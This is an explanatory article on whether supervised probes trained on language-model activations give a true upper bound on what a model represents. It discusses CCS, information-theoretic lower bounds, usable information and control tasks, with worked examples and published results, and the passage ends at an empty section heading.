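# Is a supervised probe a real ceiling on what a model internally represents?

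## What is a supervised probe, and why is its score called a ceiling?

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing the text. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a property as decodable from the model's internal state if a probe predicts it accurately on new examples. Many papers go further and call the probe's score a "ceiling", meaning the most that other methods could recover. The word can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

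### Activations, labels and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position, and the next layer takes these vectors as input. At any one layer, a text of S tokens yields a table with S rows and D columns, where D is the width of the model. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes its probes as operating on this table. Some combine the rows into a single vector before classifying, while "attention probes" learn how much weight to give each token position. Studies of truth often use only the last token's row, because in most current language models only that position can draw on the whole text.

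To build a dataset, researchers collect texts whose labels they know, run the model on each, and save the activation with its label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who fed true and false statements to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. After some processing of the activations from layer 12, their classifier judged 94% of the test statements correctly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the technique to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio then applied linear classifiers to image-recognition networks, and Azaria and Mitchell probed for the truth of statements in 2023.

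The most common type is the linear probe. It turns an activation h into a probability p:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe predicts "true" when p exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when w · h + b is positive, so a flat boundary in the space of activations separates its two predictions. The usual training method, logistic regression, fits w and b by minimising the average of −log p over the true examples and −log(1 − p) over the false ones, which penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one.

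A flat boundary cannot separate every pattern. For example, if a statement is true exactly when two coordinates of its activation have opposite signs, no weighted sum of those coordinates separates the true cases from the false ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe can separate them because it computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results. But this flexibility also lets the probe compute more of the answer itself.

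Researchers score a probe on held-out examples, which they did not use to train it. This is especially important for probes because activations have so many dimensions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) fits its supervised probes on 400 examples in 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually match every training label, even if the labels are random. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right. Many papers prefer AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 95 of 100 commands are harmless, a classifier that calls all of them harmless has an accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

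Either score depends on the model, layer, token position, probe type and dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses AUROC to choose the layer. So a model has many probe scores for truth, and if a probe score is a ceiling, the model also has many ceilings.

### Where the word came from

Before 2022, researchers who wanted an upper bound for a probe usually took it from a source other than the probe itself. Belinkov calls this bound a "skyline" and gives three examples: human performance on the task, the best published result, and a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the text. Each helps show how far the probe falls short of what is possible.

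Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the supervised probe as the upper bound in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that human labels would become unreliable as models moved on to questions people cannot check, so they wanted to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations, without using labels or trusting its output. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researchers make one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". One text is true and the other is false, and CCS needs no label showing which.

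The model processes both texts, giving activations h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". The most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

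(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term encourages consistency, meaning that the two probabilities should sum to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The confidence term does more than rule out the answer "0.5 to everything". Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the term and blocked that answer another way. On a dataset of statements about which country a city is in, average accuracy in Llama-2-7b fell from 99% to 67%, while using the confidence term alone still gave 98%. They argue that the term steers the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and that contrast pairs tend to make the difference between true and false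 one of those directions. They also found that the accuracy of CCS on some harder datasets depends heavily on the random starting point.

The loss does not determine which side of the boundary means "true", because swapping the sides everywhere does not affect consistency. Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher test accuracy. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, still includes CCS and uses its training labels only to make this choice.

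The 2022 experiments covered six models and ten datasets, with tasks ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and the researchers phrased each task in about nine ways. They compared CCS with the model's own "zero-shot" answer, which is the label the model gives the higher probability after calibration to split the answers evenly between the two labels. They also trained a logistic regression (LR) with the correct labels and wrote, "We treat LR as a ceiling since it uses labeled data." In a figure caption in the appendix, they go further and call the supervised result the "ceiling of all possible methods".

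Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression ("ceiling") | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, which is about a quarter of the distance to logistic regression. Its advantage grew when the researchers put a list of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly to 83.8% and logistic regression barely moved. (A list of correct answers had a similar effect, so it is unclear whether the model was imitating the errors.)

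T0's developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, so the labels had shaped its weights before anyone fitted a probe. Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the means for this reason, which is fair when comparing methods. But T0's calibrated zero-shot answers scored 90.5%, exactly the same as the "ceiling", and unless the two methods tied on every dataset and every phrasing, the zero-shot answers must have scored higher on some of them. Another method can therefore match a supervised probe's score, and "all possible methods" was too strong a claim even for the table in the same paper.

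These results are from 2022, on models that are tiny and weak by 2026 standards, and better unsupervised methods have appeared since. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a method that searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to the model scored 77% on grade-school mathematics problems, against 67% for CCS. Later papers have kept the label "ceiling" or the idea behind it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) adopts the label with the same justification and adds a "floor", a probe with random weights. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) uses supervised probing only as an upper bound, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still lists a "Supervised probe (ceiling)" among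 its methods.

### Four claims under one word

The most modest claim is that **no unsupervised linear method could do better on the same data**. A short argument supports this for CCS. CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answers "Yes" when the result exceeds 0.5, which is the same as p⁺ > p⁻. Because σ is an increasing function, this means w · h⁺ − w · h⁻ > 0. Burns and colleagues gave their logistic regression both activations side by side, so it could reproduce the CCS rule exactly by choosing weights w for h⁺, −w for h⁻ and a constant of zero. The best rule that logistic regression can express is therefore at least as accurate as CCS on any dataset.

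Training may not find the best rule, because logistic regression minimises a loss that only approximates the number of errors, and here it had at most 600 questions per dataset to learn from. Even so, the supervised probe's margin in 2022 was comfortable, between 7.6 and 17.7 points depending on the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports a much smaller gap for a different method, which contrasts the average activations of two groups and recovers roughly 97% of what the supervised fit achieves. The paper counts this method as unsupervised. The ceiling is a useful yardstick for methods that read the same activations in the same way. The argument does not extend to nonlinear probes, to other layers or to the model's own answers.

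A much larger claim is that the score bounds **the information in the activations**. Strictly, this means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, however powerful the decoder. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating this quantity. Some early papers inferred from a probe's failure that the information was absent. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, whom Belinkov quotes, wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues are more careful and allow that the probe may not be expressive enough.

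Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, avoids the problem by redefining "ceiling" as the best prediction that anyone could make from the model's full input. The model computes its activations from that input, so no probe can beat this limit except by luck on a finite test set. Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learn to pool the results of several studies. For one quantity the transformers needed, the probe explained 64% of the variance, while the best possible prediction from the full input would explain 82%. Because this definition separates the ceiling from the probe's score, the gap between them can be reported as a result.

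Burns and colleagues wanted to find something different, **the knowledge the model has**. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a model's weights. A probe reads only the activations those weights produced for one text, at one layer and usually at one position. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say that for CCS to work, the model must be able to judge whether the input is true and must actually be doing so while it processes the text, and that it is not clear when these conditions hold. If a model could answer a question when asked directly but does not work out the answer while reading a passing mention of the subject, a probe on that passage may score poorly, and that score would not be an upper limit on what the model knows.

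Finally, readers may take the ceiling to apply to **what the model believes**. Burns and colleagues wrote of searching for internal "beliefs" (their quotation marks), and Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* assesses both CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe as ways to measure beliefs. A supervised probe learns from labels that record what people hold to be true, and its score measures how often it agrees with those labels. If a model has a definite opinion on each of 100 questions and is wrong about 20 of them, a probe that read its opinions perfectly would score 80%. A probe that scored 90% would answer more questions correctly, but it would misreport the model's opinion on at least 10 of them.

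## Does a probe's score bound the information in the activations from above or from below?

A probe's score bounds the mutual information between the activations and the label from below. If a probe predicts the label well, the activations must carry at least that much information about it. A better decoder may always exist, so a poor score does little to show that the information is absent. The score is an upper bound only if we restrict which decoders count and the probe had enough data and trained well.

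### From a loss to a number of bits

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derived the lower bound in a few lines. Write Y for the label and h for the activation. Before anyone looks at h, the uncertainty about Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which is 1 bit when half the statements are true and half are false. The average uncertainty that remains after looking at h is the conditional entropy, H(Y | h), and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

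I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Nobody can compute H(Y | h) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(y | h) of each label given each activation. A probe supplies an estimate of that probability, q(y | h). Its cross-entropy loss L is the average of −log₂ q(y | h), where y is the correct label. Logistic regression minimises this same loss, although software usually reports it in units of the natural logarithm (dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits). The loss splits into two parts:

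L = average of −log₂ p(y | h) + average of log₂ [p(y | h) / q(y | h)]

The left-hand average is H(Y | h). The right-hand one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. For example, suppose that for some activation the label is "true" with probability 0.8. A probe that outputs 0.8 has an average loss of 0.72 bits there. A probe that outputs 0.99 has an average loss of 1.34 bits, and the extra 0.62 bits are the divergence. No probe's loss can therefore fall below H(Y | h), which gives

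I(Y; h) = H(Y) − L + KL ≥ H(Y) − L

With balanced binary labels, a probe with a held-out loss of 0.40 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.60 bits about the label. If another probe on the same activations reaches 0.25 bits, the lower bound rises to 0.75 bits, even though the activations haven't changed. Neither bound determines whether some further probe could reach 0.05 bits. The loss must come from held-out examples because a probe can memorise its training labels, and a finite test set still adds some chance error.

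Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to parts of speech in BERT, a language model from 2018. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech. They concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train. Others disagree because a powerful probe may learn the task by itself.

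Papers on truth mostly report accuracy, which also gives a lower bound when the label is a balanced yes-no one. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of *a* guarantees at least 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits. The logistic regression that Burns and colleagues called a ceiling had a mean accuracy of 83.7%, which guarantees about 0.36 bits. On this evidence, the activations could hold anything from about 0.36 bits to the full bit.

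Accuracy sometimes gives a much tighter bound than the loss, because overconfidence can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. A probe that is 99.9% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.998 bits, which guarantees almost no information, while its accuracy guarantees 0.53 bits.

### A bit that logistic regression cannot find

In the worst case, a probe recovers nothing although the activations determine the label completely. Suppose an activation encodes two independent features, a and b, along two separate directions. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they agree. (Programmers call the opposite label, "exactly one of the two", XOR, and the problem is the same.)

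| a | b | Label | a + b | Size of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | agree | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | differ | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | differ | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | agree | −2 | 2 |

Logistic regression gives each case the score w₁a + w₂b + c. The scores are c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂) in the two "agree" cases, and c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂) in the two "differ" cases. Each pair averages to c. The loss is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so two scores at equal distances on either side of c have an average loss at least as high as the loss at c. Setting both weights to zero therefore never increases the loss. The probe then gives every case the same probability, and with balanced labels the best such probability is 0.5. The loss is 1 bit, so the probe recovers 0 bits.

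*LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting concepts from activations, proves that if every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss. Conversely, if the best linear predictor under cross-entropy is a constant, the class averages must be equal.

An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes max(0, a + b) and the other computes max(0, −a − b), so their sum is 2 when the features agree and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 10 gives scores of +10 and −10, which give the correct label a probability above 0.9999 in all four cases. Increasing the multiplier brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the MLP recovers the full bit from the same activations that gave logistic regression no information. A linear probe trained to predict a or b separately would also recover a full bit.

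Logistic regression does badly here even compared with other linear rules. The rule "answer 'agree' if a + b is greater than 1" gets three of the four cases right, and its answers carry 0.31 bits of information about the label. No setting of the logistic weights can use this rule to lower the loss, because the fourth case would get a confidently wrong probability.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC has a similar problem. When the class averages are equal, a fully fitted logistic probe gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on the data it was fitted to is exactly 0.5. Other linear scores may still rank examples better than chance. None does in the example above, because the cases are symmetric, but one would if a coordinate were 0 for every false statement, 1 for two-thirds of true statements and −2 for the rest. Both averages are 0, yet the coordinate ranks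 a random true statement above a random false one two-thirds of the time. An unsupervised method that happened to pick this coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.5 for its supposed ceiling.

Something like the XOR pattern occurs in real networks. Garg re-examined published probes of Othello-GPT, a small transformer that other researchers had trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was 74% accurate, while one that classified it as "mine", "theirs" or empty was 99% accurate. On an occupied square, the disc is black exactly when "this disc belongs to the player to move" and "black is to move" are both true or both false.

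### What the input already determines

An upper limit on the information does exist, but it comes from the text and not from the probe. The model computes h from its input text S, and no computation on S can add information about Y that S lacked. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; S)

Pimentel and colleagues showed that the activations of a whole sentence hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does, if different sentences always produce different activations. Some function can then recover the sentence from its activations. This recovery is also a computation, so the data-processing inequality applies in the other direction too. In 2020 the uniqueness of activations was a mild assumption.

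Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts produce different activations, with probability one, in the usual kind of language model, which reads text from left to right. This holds even for the last token's activation alone. They take any two different prompts and treat the distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing in. A single example of weights that give the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. They then show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set during training.

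Computers round numbers, which could make different prompts produce identical activations, so the researchers also checked for this directly. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any model or layer. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the text from the activations. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered every token in 100 prompts for GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. Recovering a text from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method to future work.

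This undermines the inference from a low probe score to missing information. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

The proof also makes mutual information a poor measure of what a model represents. Take a balanced set of statements about which country a city is in. The wording of each statement determines whether it is true, so the text contains the full bit of information about the label, and therefore so does the activation. This holds for a large model that has learned a lot of geography, a tiny one that has learned none, and even a network with random weights, since the proof covers untrained models. The decoder that extracts the bit could reconstruct the sentence and look up the city in an atlas, in which case all of the geography would be in the decoder. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and write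 that a perfect probe gives insight into language and not into the activations.

So the strict upper bound exists but is nearly useless for truth. Garg sets the ceiling for published truth probes at 1, the highest possible accuracy, so no probe can exceed it, whatever the model has learned.

### Usable information

What researchers usually want to know is how much a realistic decoder can get out of the activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity for this. Choose a family V of permitted decoders, such as all logistic regressions. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve when it sees the activation, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest when it has to ignore the activation. The usable information is

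I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the lowest loss stays the same or rises. For a probe with an adjustable constant term, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), so the usable information never exceeds the mutual information. In the example with two features, the activations hold 0 bits of usable information for logistic regression and 1 bit for an MLP. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any label that a model encodes in a highly nonlinear way.

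Xu and colleagues explain the idea with encrypted messages. Messages that an army intercepts from its opponent carry a great deal of mutual information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. For an analyst who cannot break it, they contain almost no usable information. Decrypting them creates usable information but adds no mutual information. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for usable information, which makes usable information a better description of a neural network. A layer cannot add facts about the input, but it can rearrange them so that a simple decoder finds them. The same distinction applies to recovering a prompt from its activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that exactly one text is correct and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

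Experiments by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, show how much the probe family matters. They measured how much three kinds of probe could recover about the grammatical structure of English sentences, that is, which word depends on which. A restricted probe similar to those in earlier work recovered at most 23 bits per sentence. A probe with the same form as one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, recovered 28.0. A deep neural network, which stood in for an unrestricted decoder, recovered 31.2. Each number is a legitimate measure of what that kind of probe can recover. The researchers preferred the attention-shaped probe because they wanted to know how much an attention head could extract. With that probe, an untrained network of the same design yielded far less than the trained models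 did, a difference that mutual information would not have shown.

Measuring usable information still requires choosing a decoder, but it makes the choice explicit. For an engineer who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe, linearly usable information is the right quantity to measure.

### When the score is an upper bound

By definition, no member of a family has a lower expected loss than the family's best member. If a supervised probe has come close to that best member, its loss is a limit for every other method that reads the same activations with a decoder from the same family, whether or not the method uses labels. The following all have to hold:

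- The methods read the same layer and token positions.
- They use decoders from the same family.
- The texts come from the same distribution and have the same labels.
- The comparison uses the measure of success that the probe was trained to optimise.
- The probe had enough data, and its training found a solution close to the best one.

A change in any of these can move the limit. In the 2022 grammar experiments, the attention-shaped probe recovered the most at layer 7 of BERT and at layer 9 of RoBERTa, a related model. The limit also depends on the texts. When Garg ran the study-pooling transformers on data where random error accounted for more of the variation than usual, the share of variance that the best possible prediction from the full input could explain fell from 82% to 47%. The probe's share fell from 64% to 40%, so it still recovered a similar part of what was available. Without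 the figures for the best possible prediction, the probe's lower score would look like a failure of the model.

Even when every condition holds, the score is an upper bound only within the family. The full ordering, apart from chance error in the test set, is

H(Y) − L ≤ I_V(h → Y) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; S)

Three separate gaps can lie between the score on the left and the mutual information. The **family gap** is the information that no decoder in the family can extract. The **finite-sample gap** is the extra loss that arises because the probe that fits the training examples best is not the one that predicts new examples best. The **optimisation gap** is the extra loss from training that stops before it finds the best fit. (This last gap can be negative, since stopping early sometimes helps on new examples.)

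If the text determines the label in the earlier example, a perfect decoder would have a loss of zero, while the trained probe has a loss of 0.40 bits. The best possible linear probe might have a loss of 0.15 bits, and the linear probe that best fits the available training data might have a loss of 0.35. The family gap would then be 0.15 bits, the finite-sample gap 0.20 and the optimisation gap 0.05. More labelled data could reduce the trained probe's loss to 0.20 without changing the family. A researcher who saw only the 0.40 could not distinguish this case from one in which the family gap was 0.40 and more data would not reduce the loss.

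For logistic regression, the optimisation gap is usually the easiest to close, because the loss is convex and training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, as it can with an MLP. The finite-sample gap is harder to rule out. One check is to compare a fully fitted probe's loss on its training data with its loss on held-out data. On average, the training loss is lower than the best loss the probe family could achieve, and the held-out loss is higher. If the two are nearly equal, more data will not help much.

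Xu and colleagues also proved a guarantee on how far an estimate of usable information from N training examples can be from the true value. One term shrinks with the square root of N, and another depends on how flexible the family is. With 600 examples, probabilities between 1% and 99%, and 90% confidence, the first term alone allows an error of 1.3 bits, which is more than a yes-no label contains. Reducing it to 0.1 bits would take about 100,000 examples. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee isn't enough to establish a ceiling from a few hundred labels.

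Finite-sample gaps also appear in practice, with far more data than that. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations must carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they determine the word and also reflect its context. But the BERT probe recovered more than the fastText probe in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, with almost 38,000 training words, its loss was 0.36 bits, against 0.23 for fastText. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. Treating the BERT probe's score as a ceiling would have underestimated the information in BERT's activations for Turkish by at least 0.13 bits.

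Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. Under certain conditions, this amount converges to the usable information as N grows. With few examples it can be negative, because a learner that fits a misleading pattern predicts worse than one that ignores the activation. This happened in their experiments with BERT when data were very scarce. BERT's many dimensions led the learner to overfit, and it would have predicted better from label frequencies alone.

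The 2022 study of CCS has this problem. Burns and colleagues had about 600 labelled training questions for each full-sized dataset and 300 for the smallest, but their logistic regression had thousands of inputs because it read both activations of a contrast pair. For GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, it had 8,192 inputs. With so many more inputs than examples, the training loss can usually approach zero whatever the labels are, so it can't be used to estimate the best achievable loss. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the one the researcher gets depends on details such as the penalty on large weights.

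The reported 83.7% is therefore best read as a lower estimate of what a linear probe could achieve on those activations. CCS still scored lower than logistic regression in a fair comparison on the same questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. If more labels had raised logistic regression's accuracy to 88%, CCS's four-point gain over the models' own answers would have covered 19% of the distance from those answers to logistic regression, instead of 24%.

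## Has a high-scoring probe read the answer or learned the task?

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe read the answer from the activations or learned to work it out. A probe learns from labels as well as activations, so it can give correct answers that the model never computed. Its score is a lower bound on the information in the activations, as the previous section explained, but it can overstate how much of the task the model has done.

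The tiny model in the previous section's example has learned no geography, but its activations still show which city and country a statement mentions. If the training set labels several wordings of "Lyon is in France" as true, a flexible probe can learn to answer "true" whenever it detects Lyon and France together. The probe will then get a new wording right, but it learned where Lyon is from the labels, not from the model. CCS is trained without labels, so it can't learn this. Part of the gap between CCS and a supervised "ceiling" may be knowledge that the probe learned from the labels.

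### Random labels for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the activation for one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text with almost 40,000 training sentences.

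Their control task keeps the sentences and activations but replaces the tags. For each distinct word, or "word type", they draw one tag at random, following the frequencies of the real tags. If "cat" is assigned "preposition", it has that tag everywhere in the training and test sentences. The draws are independent of each other and of a word's meaning, grammar and context, so the tags of "cat" and "dog" don't help predict the tag of "horse". To do well, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and output the tag that the word had in training. For words that weren't in the training sentences, it can do no better than guessing.

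Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| The same MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

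The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real task could come from memorising more. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 12 points on the control task and by almost nothing on the real one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but here it made selectivity slightly worse.

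Selectivity is not a probe's accuracy corrected for memorisation. A value of 4.5 shows that the MLP could have memorised a lot, but not whether it did so on the real task, where an easier rule may have been available. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the one-hidden-layer MLP had a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it learned random attachment rules slightly better than English syntax. This does not show that ELMo's activations contain no syntax.

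Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network that sits on top of ELMo's word vectors. The linear probe's results for part-of-speech tagging were as follows:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 have higher accuracy but lower selectivity than probes on layer 2. By accuracy alone, layer 2 is hardly better than a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. A probe on layer 2 would then have to rely more on grammatical features that the model has computed.

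The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Layer 2 has higher selectivity only because its control accuracy is 6 points lower, and its accuracy on the real tags is also lower. A layer that only made individual words harder to identify would also gain selectivity, without representing grammar any better.

### Is there a difference between reading and learning?

Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. A probe can only succeed on new examples if the activation contains information about the label, so in information terms, learning the task well is the same as reading the activation well. This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has learned geography from the one that has learned none, whose activations also contain the full bit. The remaining question is how hard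 the answer is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that this "ease of extraction" matters, but left it to others to define.

They also criticised the control task for giving a word the same tag in every sentence, unlike real English, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. This makes the task so simple that a lookup table with no trained weights solves it as well as anything can. They asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since knowing a language includes knowing many individual words.

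The two groups drew opposite conclusions from the same mistakes. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged proper names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plurals, and their linear probe did this less. They suspected that the MLP was combining clues in a way the model did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall and was therefore less misleading.

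Their own alternative, the control function, leaves the labels alone and degrades the activation. A function c replaces each activation h with a fixed vector for the word, which discards the context. The "gain" is the information that this step destroys:

G = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

In practice, researchers train one probe on h and another on c(h), then subtract the first loss from the second to get the gain from context. Both probes can memorise each word's usual tag, so memorisation largely cancels out. For English part-of-speech tags, the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with fastText's fixed word vectors, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4% of the labels' entropy. For the grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12%. Most of the score of a probe on BERT therefore comes from information that is available from the words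 without their context.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between reading the answer and learning the task. They point out that a probe can have a low loss because the activations are rich in information or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely, and they equate the close fit with learning the task. However, even a perfect fit cannot raise the estimated information above the true amount, so a close fit is not quite what Hewitt and Liang were worried about.

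Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that selectivity and gain have nearly the same error when both are computed from losses and the randomisation is perfect. They then trained probes with over 10,000 settings and reported that the two criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single criterion gives correlations that are just as low. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are noisy, and that researchers who pick a probe by selectivity will often pick a different one than they would by gain.

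### A control task that the model helps to solve

The control task rests on the assumption that, in Hewitt and Liang's words, it "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that breaks it. They used the language model itself as the readout. They froze GPT-2, placed 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, and took the label from the model's prediction of the next token. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

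| Readout | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The evidence conflicts on how much prompting learns by itself. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for logistic regression, which suggests that it learns the most. The copy with random weights suggests the opposite, because there prompting does barely better than always naming the most common tag (12.6% on the real tags and 6.6% on the random ones), while the MLP still gets almost half of the tags right.

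Accuracy on the control task depends on the underlying model as well as the readout. For prompting, it fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when the model changed. A trained model makes each word's identity easy to find, and a readout can use that identity to look up the word's random tag. Control accuracy therefore measures both the readout's capacity and how accessible word identity is. ELMo's layers had already hinted at this, since the same linear probe memorised less well on layer 2. Li and colleagues add that their 200 prompt vectors are also trainable, so prompting can still learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model.

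### Counting the effort of extraction

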